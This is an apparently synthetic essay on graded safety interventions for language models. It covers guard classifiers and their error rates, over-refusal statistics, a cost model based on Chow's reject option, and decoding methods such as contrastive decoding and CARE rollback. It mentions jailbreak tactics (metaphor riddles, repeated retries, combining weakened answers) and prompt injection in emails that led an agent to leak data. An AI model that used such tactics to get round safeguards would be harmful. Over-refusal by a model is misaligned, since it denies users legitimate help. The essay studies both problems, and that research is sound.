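# Graded interventions between allowing and blocking language model outputs

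## What lies between allowing and blocking

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually run safety checks that estimate whether a request, or the answer a model is writing, could help someone do harm. If the estimate is high, the usual response is to block the whole answer, either by withholding it with a filter or by having the model refuse. Graded interventions change or weaken the answer without withholding all of it. A system can make some words less likely, rule out certain outputs, alter the model's internal state, rewrite a passage, answer in part, or hand the request to a less capable model.

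AI developers already use interventions between allowing and blocking. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists modifying a response alongside blocking it as a common intervention, and describes developers matching the strength of the intervention to the severity of the threat. It is less clear whether a modified answer is better than a refusal. Honest users lose less when the check is wrong, but a quietly weakened answer may pass for a good one, whereas a refusal is an obvious failure.

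### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes in everything so far, both the prompt and its own unfinished answer, and computes a long series of intermediate numbers, its activations. From the last of these it derives a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

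$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator chooses. If the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 87%. Lowering the first token's logit from 2 to 0 at a temperature of 1 reduces its probability to 21% and makes the second token the most likely, at 58%.

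The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) ran the safety experiments in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* at a temperature of 0.1, because such a low setting concentrates the draws on the answer a typical user would get.

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt $x$ and on all the tokens before it:

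$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A change to one token therefore affects the tokens that follow. An answer that opens with "Sorry" will most likely continue as a refusal and one that opens with "Sure" as help, even if a single random draw decided between them. Saglam and Kalogerias describe the outputs of safety-trained models as bimodal, clustering around refusing and complying. This could make it hard to get a response in between, since a weak intervention may do nothing and a slightly stronger one may switch the whole answer.

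### Guard classifiers and their errors

A guard classifier is a separate model that estimates whether a request or an answer is unsafe. Some guards are language models that developers have fine-tuned for the job. Others are linear probes, which are small formulas applied to the main model's activations and take very little compute to run. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories of harm. OpenAI does not disclose the threshold between yes and no.

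How well a guard works depends heavily on what text it is given. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user poses a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" and the model replies, in the same metaphors, with directions for making hydrochloric acid. The answer looks harmless on its own. The paper's exchange classifier reads it together with the request, in batches of tokens as the model writes. Testers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against this classifier, about half the rate for an older design that judged request and answer separately (13 in 695,000).

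*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards, defines the false negative rate as the proportion of unsafe content that a guard classifies as safe, and the false positive rate as the proportion of safe content that it classifies as unsafe. A guard with a high false positive rate denies users harmless answers. Moving a guard's threshold lowers one rate but raises the other. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports a guard with a false positive rate of 2.7% and a false negative rate of 2.0% at a threshold of 0.42.

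Even with these low error rates, a guard could stop far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests may be rare. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million requests, the guard would catch 980 of the 1,000 harmful ones but also stop about 27,000 harmless ones, so about 96% of its interventions would be mistakes.

Large public services therefore intervene far less often. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of live traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues reduced this to 0.05% in a trial on real traffic. Refusing so little traffic requires a guard with finely spread scores, which some guards don't produce. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that reasons in words before giving its verdict. Of its scores, 99.8% were at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. At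 a false positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error, but for some policies it cannot eliminate both. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define a guard as a computable function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 for block or 0 for pass. They assume a model that can produce any finite string, and prove that an error-free guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. An algorithm can check a list of banned phrasings, but generally none can decide, for every program, whether it would do something forbidden when run. If a guard for such an undecidable policy erred on only finitely many strings, correcting those errors would produce an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible. Every guard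 for such a policy must therefore err on infinitely many strings, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem concerns the number of strings a guard gets wrong, and Amer and colleagues stress that it sets no minimum error rate in ordinary use.

The theorem concerns a guard with only two possible verdicts, but its result also applies to systems with a richer set of responses. If a system altered every forbidden answer to some degree and left every permitted answer untouched, checking whether it had altered the text would amount to a perfect guard, which the theorem excludes. Graded interventions can make mistakes less harmful but cannot eliminate them, and the mistakes will include false interventions, in which a system changes an answer that was already safe.

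### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programming question with an alarming verb. Training that makes a model refuse toxic prompts more often can also make it refuse harmless prompts that resemble them.

Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of safe requests that sound suspicious. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) traces these collections from XSTest, which has 250 handwritten prompts, to OR-Bench, which has 80,000. It also reports that invoking legal authority made models refuse more often. Concurrent work it cites found the same for explicit authorisation in cybersecurity, so an honest user cannot count on fixing an over-refusal by explaining who they are.

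Both the model and the guard around it can reject benign requests. Anthropic reported that in its cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the underlying model rarely over-refused, but that Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers with a wide margin and expected them to keep blocking some benign uses.

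Security professionals have been among the most vocal critics of restrictive models. In *The safety penalty*, a post on Cisco's Talos blog, Bianco (2026) argued that these models hamper teams responding to live incidents. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, said in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on refusals in cybersecurity, that a defender can hardly confirm a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Defenders may therefore most need help with the requests that look most like attacks.

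Weaker responses are attractive mainly because a block discards the whole answer, however likely it is that the user was innocent. People also react badly to flat refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had 480 people rate prepared responses and found that direct refusals drew the worst reactions, while general information without actionable detail did best among the alternatives to full compliance. The study measured perceptions, so it cannot show whether people got what they needed. The practitioners in InternetUA's report, however, complained that the same request might get a full answer one day, a safely shortened one the next, and a refusal on another. A shortened answer is not obviously better than a refusal for someone who has to rely on the result.

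### Where a system can act

The earliest place to intervene is the prompt. An operator can place standing safety instructions before the conversation, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, handled harmful requests better with such instructions. A system can also change the request itself. *ReFrame* (2026) uses a small model to rewrite a risky request into one with a related but safe goal, such as prevention or a lawful alternative, before passing it to the main model. It leaves ordinary-looking requests unchanged.

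Saglam and Kalogerias alter the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. Their method makes small random changes to these numbers, has the model answer each version, scores the answers with OpenAI's moderation service, and shifts the embeddings in the direction that lowers the score. Two such steps typically eliminated nearly all flagged answers on five models. The altered embeddings always decoded to the original words, so a record of the prompt's text would not show the change.

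A system can also alter a model's activations or logits, but only if it has access to them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that closed services commonly filter inputs and outputs or rewrite prompts for their customers, and that some black-box interfaces do not give developers probability scores. Someone running an open model has access to all its internal values, while a customer of a closed service can usually change only the input and output text, or choose another model.

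| Graded intervention | Where it acts | Access it needs | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction or rewritten request | Prompt | Input text | Rarely |
| Adjusted embeddings | Prompt, in numerical form | Input embeddings | No |
| Activation steering | Activations | Model internals | No |
| Shifted token probabilities | Logits | Logits at each step | No |
| Constrained decoding | Logits | Logits, or a setting the provider offers | Sometimes, from the form of the output |
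| Rewriting or redaction | Finished text | Output text | Redaction usually; rewriting only if marked |
| Partial answer | Prompt, or training beforehand | Input text or weights | Only if the answer admits the gap |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Choice of model | Control over routing | Only with a notice |

The last column describes what happens when the operator adds no explanation. Almost any of these interventions could come with a notice, so secrecy is largely a design choice. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that limited some answers without showing it, then switched to a visible fallback.

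Partial answers can come from a runtime intervention or from safety training. A runtime intervention acts while a deployed model is answering and leaves its weights unchanged, whereas safety training changes the weights in advance. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) compares fine-tuning with two runtime measures, a safety prompt and an adjustment to the model's internal routing. A model that has learned to give partial answers, as in safe-completion training, produces a graded response without any runtime intervention. The user may receive the same text either way, but the operator can log or switch off only the runtime intervention, because trained behavior is spread through the weights.

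A graded response is also different from a graded risk score. Cunningham and colleagues send every exchange through a classifier that uses little compute and pass the suspicious ones, about a tenth of traffic in one version, to a more accurate classifier. The assessment is finely graded, but the outcome is still an answer or a refusal. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a guard that decides a case only when its confidence is high and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. This too changes who makes the decision but not the range of outcomes. Conversely, a yes-or-no detector can trigger a graded response, such as a fallback or a rewrite.

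### Hard cases

Some responses sit awkwardly between a block and a graded intervention. The best test is what reaches the user, whatever the designers intended.

A guard that checks an answer during generation may stop it after the user has seen several paragraphs. The intervention is meant to block the answer, but its effect is graded because part of the answer gets through. The residual harm, which is the fraction of the full answer's harm that remains, depends on where the dangerous part falls in the text. If the interface held the text back until the guard finished, the same verdict would block the whole answer.

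A warning attached to a complete answer changes the text without removing any content. It technically meets the definition, but residual harm stays at essentially 100% for a reader who means harm and skips the warning. Evidence that users tolerate warnings is therefore weak evidence about interventions that remove content.

Refusals that offer an alternative are harder to classify. Zheng and colleagues distinguish redirection, which declines the request and offers related information, from partial compliance, which gives vague or incomplete information without stating a refusal. They class both as refusals in their user study. Judged by what reaches the user, redirection is a block, because it provides none of the requested answer, while partial compliance is a graded intervention. *Carolina Guide* (2026), a system that answers questions about university policy, uses both blocks and graded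 interventions. It corrects minor violations in a draft answer, which is a graded intervention. When it rejects a question as out of scope, it may suggest acceptable rewordings to click on, which is more useful than a bare refusal but still a block. The rewriting in *ReFrame* is also hard to classify. If the answer to the neighbouring question contains nothing the user asked for, the user has been blocked without being told.

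Benchmarks score these cases differently. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal as over-refusal when the prompt is harmless. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, describes how two testing firms scored Fable 5 when it fell back to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis included the weaker model's answers in Fable 5's results. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

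## When a middle response can beat a block

A graded intervention can be the best choice when nobody can tell whether a request is innocent or harmful, even though a full answer would be better for an innocent request and a block would be better for a harmful one. A small loss model shows when this is the case.

Suppose a request is harmful with probability $p$. Allowing a harmful request costs $H$, and blocking a legitimate one costs $B$. A graded intervention leaves a fraction $g$ of the harm (the residual harm) and destroys a fraction $h$ of the answer's value to a legitimate user (the lost usefulness). Answering a legitimate request in full costs nothing, and neither does blocking a harmful one. The expected costs are then:

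$$\text{allow: } pH \qquad \text{block: } (1-p)B \qquad \text{graded: } pgH + (1-p)hB$$

### The range where a graded response is cheapest

The graded response costs less than allowing if the harm it prevents, $p(1-g)H$, is greater than the usefulness it destroys, $(1-p)hB$. It costs less than blocking if the usefulness it saves, $(1-p)(1-h)B$, is greater than the harm it lets through, $pgH$. Rearranging both conditions gives a lower and an upper limit on the odds that the request is harmful:

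$$\frac{hB}{(1-g)H} < \frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{(1-h)B}{gH}$$

Some value of $p$ meets both conditions only if the left side is smaller than the right. $H$ and $B$ cancel, leaving $gh < (1-g)(1-h)$, which simplifies to $g + h < 1$.

A system can reach the line $g + h = 1$ by allowing some requests at random and blocking the rest, without altering any answers. If it allowed 20% of requests, 20% of the harm would remain and 80% of the usefulness would be lost. A graded intervention has to do better than random blocking to be worth building.

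When $H = 100$, $B = 1$, $g = 0.2$ and $h = 0.3$, the graded response has the lowest expected loss for $p$ between about 0.37% and 3.4%.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 0.90 | 2.27 |

The graded response has its greatest advantage where allowing and blocking have the same expected loss, which here is at a probability of about 0.99%. Its expected loss there is exactly $g + h$ times that of either alternative, which is half in this example.

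Changing $H$ or $B$ moves the range but does not widen it. The upper limit on the odds is always $(1-g)(1-h)/gh$ times the lower one, or about nine times in the example. If the harm were a hundred times worse, with $H = 10{,}000$, the range would run from about 0.004% to 0.035%. For catastrophic harms, a graded response with these values of $g$ and $h$ only makes sense for requests that are almost certainly innocent, and blocking is better for anything more suspicious.

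The graded response can also be best over a range of probabilities that no request falls into. In the earlier example of a guard screening traffic with one harmful request in a thousand, a flagged request has a 3.5% chance of being harmful, and one that passes has about a 0.002% chance. With the losses assumed here, blocking is narrowly the best response to flagged requests, and allowing is clearly best for the rest. The graded response would be useful only if the guard's scores separated mildly suspicious requests from very suspicious ones.

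### Chow's reject option and Yao's three regions

The theory of a third option for doubtful cases goes back to 1970, when Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to classify. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If a wrong classification costs 1 and declining costs $c$, the classifier should decline whenever $p$ lies between $c$ and $1-c$. The model above reduces to this rule when $H = B = 1$ and $g = h = c$. The condition $g + h < 1$ then becomes $c < 1/2$, which means that declining must cost less than the average cost of guessing at random.

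Chow also found that rejecting more cases has diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold, so a classifier prevents the most errors per rejection with the first cases it rejects.

In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a model to decline to make a prediction. A case may be ambiguous, because similar inputs belong to different classes, or it may be novel, because it resembles nothing in the training data. If an ambiguous request really has a 1% chance of being harmful, a guard can use that estimate of $p$ in the cost model, but it may have no sound estimate for a newly invented attack.

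Yiyu Yao's three-way decision theory treats the middle region as a decision in its own right. University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes a positive region for acceptance, a negative region for rejection and a boundary region for abstaining or deferring, separated by two thresholds that follow from the costs. With the costs used here, and with acceptance meaning that the system answers in full, the thresholds are:

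$$\alpha = \frac{(1-g)H}{(1-g)H + hB} \qquad \beta = \frac{gH}{gH + (1-h)B}$$

The system allows a request if the probability that it is legitimate is at least $\alpha$, blocks it if the probability is at most $\beta$, and gives a graded response in between. In the example, $\alpha$ is about 99.6% and $\beta$ is about 96.6%. These are the earlier limits subtracted from one. Yao's requirement that $\alpha$ exceed $\beta$ is equivalent to $g + h < 1$.

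*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applied the theory to robots controlled by language models. For each instruction, the robot must execute it, ask a question or refuse. Executing an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 20, and refusing a clear one has a penalty of 4. Asking has a penalty of 2 if the instruction is unsafe and 1 if it is clear, so $g = 0.1$ and $h = 0.25$ in the notation above. If the instruction must be either clear or unsafe, asking has the lowest expected penalty when the probability that it is unsafe is between about 5% and 60%. On household instructions, the method's average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, including stating the penalties in the model's prompt. Across all the tests, the method executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions.

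Derner's results also show that the method depends heavily on finely graded probabilities. One version estimated the probabilities only from a vote among ten sampled verdicts, which were often unanimous. This version never executed a clear instruction with two of the six model configurations.

Deferring is only partly analogous to giving a graded answer. Asking a question can bring in information that settles the case, so part of the benefit of deferring is a better decision later. A weakened answer provides no new information unless the user replies, and by then any harm it contains has already reached them.

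### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that $p$ is known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's rule makes the same assumption and cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly estimated. A guard's score is not necessarily a probability, and the thresholds that developers choose on test sets may not suit live traffic. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the guard classified harmful prompts best at a threshold of 0.60, but the guard and model together did best at 0.74. Of the 970 test prompts, 720 were harmful. In real traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer, the same score would correspond to a much lower $p$.

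The model also treats each request as a single event, whereas attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each with the same wording. For half of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful under their stricter evaluation.

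Attackers can also combine answers. Suppose each weakened answer reveals an independently chosen fifth of the harmful content. Six answers would then reveal about 74% of it on average, and with $h = 0.3$ the sum $g + h$ would exceed 1. An operator who measures $g$ on single answers could therefore deploy an intervention that does worse against persistent attackers than random blocking would.

Retries weaken refusals too, so it is optimistic to assume that a block leaves no harm. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) examined four open models that refused every test request when they always chose the most likely next token. They followed the likely alternative continuations and added up the probabilities of those that ended in harm. The totals ranged from 0.004 to 0.211. If a block left 10% of the harm, the upper limit in the worked example would rise from 3.4%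 to about 6.5%, because the graded response would be compared with a weaker alternative. This adjustment applies to refusals by the model itself, not to a filter that withholds the finished text, because the user then sees nothing the model wrote.

Harm also need not shrink in proportion to the information removed. Some harms require every step of a long procedure. Omitting one step can then bring $g$ close to zero, even if most of the text remains, but only if the reader cannot work out that step or look it up. Otherwise, $g$ stays close to one.

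*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which the danger added by language models depends on which outcome is counted. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had language models without safety classifiers. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the other group, but the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models added no measurable danger in the time available if only a finished virus can do harm, but they added some if people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its success rates are weak evidence of what current models would enable.

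The values of $g$ and $h$ also depend on who is asking. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied only biology novices but still recruited two groups, giving coding tasks to people with technical backgrounds and written tasks to people without them. An answer that explains a software flaw but omits the working code keeps most of its value for a student and loses nearly all of it for a defender who must reproduce the flaw. It gives a novice attacker little help, but an expert attacker can write the missing code. The operator has to choose one policy for all of them, and a few capable attackers can dominate the average because they could do the most damage.

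For some users $h$ may be greater than 1, because a person who relies on an answer without knowing it is incomplete can end up worse off than one who got a refusal and looked elsewhere. If $h$ is greater than 1 on average for legitimate users, no value of $p$ makes the graded response the best choice.

### Measuring the harm that remains

Most safety tests report an attack success rate, the proportion of attacks that lead to a harmful response. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) still uses this binary measure, counting each response as violating or not and comparing the rate under attack with the rate for unmodified prompts. Such a rate can be used to estimate how often a defence fails, but not to estimate $g$, because an answer with one dangerous hint and an answer with complete instructions each count as one violation.

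The result also depends on what the evaluator counts as success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) criticised earlier tests for treating any response that did not refuse as a successful attack, and proposed scoring how specific and convincing the response was. As Nguyen and colleagues write the formula, the score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are ratings from 1 to 5 for specificity and convincingness. A vague answer with $s = 2$ and $c = 3$ scores 0.375.

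Nguyen and colleagues compared this approach with a search for refusal phrases. Attacks that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by the phrase search but only 2.7% by the StrongREJECT criteria. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English. But they counted StrongREJECT scores above 0.5 as successes, which makes the graded score binary again. That rule counts the vague answer above as a failed attack and the phrase search counts it as a successful one, so neither method is much help in judging an intervention designed to produce vague answers.

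Severity scales keep more information than attack success rates do. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades an AI agent's actions from L0, no harmful effect, to L6, a chain of escalating harmful actions. The test planted malicious instructions in emails and files that agents read. One defence, which marks untrusted text with delimiters, reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini, a small older model, from 48% to 40%. In the same runs, however, the number of episodes at the two highest levels rose from one to three. Another defence removed dangerous tools and reduced the measured success rate from 40% to zero, but in one episode the agent still passed information to the attacker by inviting them to a calendar event.

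These counts are too small to establish that the delimiters made the worst outcomes more common, but they show that the success rate can fall while failures become more severe. The scale also doesn't give $g$ directly, because it ranks outcomes without measuring how much worse one is than another. Someone still has to decide how many irreversible deletions are as bad as giving an outsider access once.

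### Measuring the usefulness that is lost

Over-refusal rates are the usual estimate of the burden on legitimate users. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether because of the model or a filter. The rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts are tested. A prompt that encouraged the model to refuse produced false refusals on 39% of one harmless set and 86% of a sample from OR-Bench, a large collection of suspicious-sounding prompts.

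A developer cannot infer how often a model refuses harmless requests from how often it complies with harmful ones. In an audit of 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between the two ($r = -0.032$), so developers need to measure both. Even then, a count of refusals does not distinguish a weakened answer from a full one.

*UtilityBench* (2026) comes closer to modelling how bad each outcome is. It sets a separate penalty for each wrong answer and another for unnecessary refusals, so two models with the same accuracy can receive different scores if one makes worse mistakes. However, it includes only two actions, answering and refusing, and counts a request for clarification as a refusal.

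Estimating $h$ requires a rating of how much help remains. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) rates the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. In a user study, Zheng and colleagues found that partial compliance lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. If those ratings measured usefulness, $h$ would be below 0.5. But they measured perceptions, and the participants were acting out motives assigned by the researchers. A trial like the one in biology, with legitimate tasks and weakened answers, would be a better test.

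*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) grades each response for both harm, from 0 to 3, and helpfulness, from 1 to 4. The benchmark has 115 sets of prompts, each presenting one task with benign, ambiguous and malicious intent. In principle, comparing full and weakened answers to the same prompts on these scales would give estimates of both $g$ and $h$. However, the benchmark's main score classifies answers only as safe or unsafe and gives every unsafe answer a utility of zero, so reducing severe harm to mild harm may earn no credit.

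Their results suggest that how cautious an answer looks is a poor guide to $g$. On ambiguous prompts, a language model grader judged 58% of high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that first reframed the request as a safer task. These percentages don't isolate the effect of being vague, because the models chose which kind of answer to give and may have given high-level answers to riskier prompts. The grader's harm scores on ambiguous prompts also differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on the four-level scale, compared with 0.56 points among the human raters. The measurement is therefore least reliable for the requests where a graded response is most likely to be useful.

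## Changing the probabilities of words

An operator with access to the model's logits can make a harmful answer less likely without ruling out any word. The operator can apply a constant penalty to a few words, or use a second model to estimate how likely each possible next token is to lead to a harmful answer and adjust the logits accordingly.

### A fixed bias on chosen tokens

The simplest method adds a constant $b$, the logit bias, to a token's logit. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies the token's probability by $e^b$. Dividing by the new total makes the probabilities add up to one again:

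$$p'_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{b_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{b_j}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the operator gives the first a bias of −2. Since $e^{-2}$ is about 0.135, the first token's weight falls to 0.081 and the three weights add up to 0.481. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21, which keeps the second token three times as likely as the third.

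A bias of $b$ multiplies a token's odds by $e^b$, so it changes the token's probability much less when the model is nearly certain of it. A token with a probability of 99.9% has odds of 999 to 1. A bias of −2 lowers them to about 135 to 1, which is still a probability of 99.3%. A bias of −10 would lower the probability to 4%, but would almost eliminate the token wherever the model was less sure of it. If the program adds the bias before dividing by the temperature, the temperature scales the bias too, so at a temperature of 0.1 a bias of −2 has the effect of −20.

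The more serious problem is that the bias is the same in every context. A bias of −2 on "kill" cuts the odds of the word about sevenfold, both in a threat and in an explanation of how to stop a frozen program. No value of $b$ can lower the odds only in the threat, because $b$ does not depend on the rest of the sentence, which determines whether the word is harmful. The probability taken from "kill" goes to the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, so much of it may go to a synonym.

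Often no single word makes an answer harmful. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. After Mistral 7B had offered to "provide some", the answer went on to planning a theft if the next word was "advice" and to appraising jewellery if it was "tips", though neither word would be on a list of dangerous words.

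### Subtracting an unsafe model

A second model can supply an adjustment that depends on context. DExperts, a method from 2021, uses two small models alongside the main one: an expert trained on acceptable text and an anti-expert trained on toxic text. Each token's probability is multiplied by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, raised to a power $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

$$p'(t) \propto p_{\text{base}}(t)\left(\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(t)}{p_{\text{anti}}(t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

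Where the expert and anti-expert agree, the ratio is one and the main model's probabilities don't change. The method is gentle, but it can do little to reduce toxicity. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reran it on GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, with prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The proportion of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in three tries fell only from 64% to 56%, with almost no loss of fluency. GeDi, another method from that period, reduced the proportion to 25% but made the text noticeably less fluent.

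Contrastive decoding uses only two models. Researchers first used it to improve open-ended writing, with a large model as the expert and a small one as the "amateur" whose habits the method suppresses. In the safety version that Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *CARE*, the expert is the model answering the user and the amateur is one that readily gives unsafe answers. The system subtracts the amateur's logits from the expert's:

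$$\ell'(t) = \ell_{\text{expert}}(t) - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{amateur}}(t)$$

This amounts to dividing the expert's probability by the amateur's probability raised to the power $\alpha$. The formula penalises tokens the amateur favours, even on harmless questions. For example, an unsafe amateur gives an ordinary answer when asked where California is, and the formula penalises that answer too. If the two models agree exactly, the formula leaves $(1-\alpha)$ times the expert's logits, which is equivalent to raising the temperature to $1/(1-\alpha)$. The temperature doubles at $\alpha = 0.5$, and at $\alpha = 1$ every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely.

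A pilot experiment by Hu and colleagues shows roughly this pattern. The expert was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the amateur was an uncensored version of the same model with a system prompt that encouraged unsafe answers. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the proportion of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. The quality score for answers that had needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to almost zero. This score is the percentage of comparisons that the answers won against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge.

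At full strength, the method therefore did worse than blocking 47% of all answers at random, which would have reduced harmful answers just as much and kept 53% of the good ones.

### Going back when a guard objects

Hu and colleagues' system, CARE, leaves the model alone until a guard classifier flags the text. In the main tests, it kept the newest 40 tokens in a buffer that the user could not yet see, and the guard checked the request and the answer so far every 20 tokens. If the guard flagged the text, the system deleted the buffer, returned the model to its earlier state and regenerated that part of the answer with an intervention switched on. It could do this up to five times.

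The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and questions from BeaverTails, a safety test set. Hu and colleagues compared several ways of regenerating the deleted text. One was ARGS, which adds a weighted safety score to each likely token and picks the token with the highest total. Another was CARE's own method, introspection, in which the model writes a short criticism of its answer and the system inserts it into the text.

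| Method | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on all text | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| Rollback, then ordinary sampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Rollback, then ARGS | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Rollback, then introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |
| One rollback, then contrastive decoding to the end | 3.54% | 45.41 | 39.91 |

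The contrastive rows all use $\alpha = 1$. This subtraction ruined the text when applied everywhere, but quality stayed near 50 when the system used it only after a flag. Most of the damage in the pilot therefore came from intervening in answers that didn't need it. ARGS also gave fewer harmful answers and higher quality when used only after a flag than when applied to all text, which had left 11.59% of answers harmful with a quality of 53.12.

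Trying again without any intervention achieved little, probably because the model tended to give much the same answer. Introspection did far better, but it may not always produce a response between allowing and blocking. The inserted criticism begins with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and an answer that turns into an apology is likely to continue as a refusal. That phrase alone, without the instruction to reflect, cut harmful answers to 6.09%. Some of the gain may therefore come from blocking the rest of the answer, and the rate of harmful answers does not distinguish those cases from answers that stayed useful.

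Rolling back further reduced harmful answers more than allowing more retries. With a single retry, lengthening the buffer from 20 to 60 tokens cut harmful answers to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. With a 20-token buffer, allowing up to 28 retries left the rate at around 4.5%. One likely reason is that an answer often starts heading towards harm well before the guard can recognise it, so a short rollback restarts after that point. Quality fell gradually as the buffer length or the retry limit increased.

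### The ideal rule

The amateur's logits and a guard's verdict are both substitutes for the quantity that matters when choosing a token: the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model picks it. Call this $V(t)$, and let $S$ be the event that the finished answer is safe. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each next token among the answers that end safely:

$$p(t \mid \text{text so far}, S) = \frac{p(t \mid \text{text so far})\,V(t)}{\sum_u p(u \mid \text{text so far})\,V(u)}$$

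The three tokens from before had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If, in a dangerous context, the first leads to a safe ending 10% of the time, the second 90% and the third 80%, multiplying each probability by the token's chance of a safe ending gives weights of 0.06, 0.27 and 0.08. After normalizing, the new probabilities are about 0.15, 0.66 and 0.20, close to what the fixed bias of −2 produced. In a harmless context, where all three tokens are equally likely to end safely, the values of $V$ cancel and the probabilities stay the same, whereas the fixed bias would lower the first token's probability as much as it did in the dangerous context.

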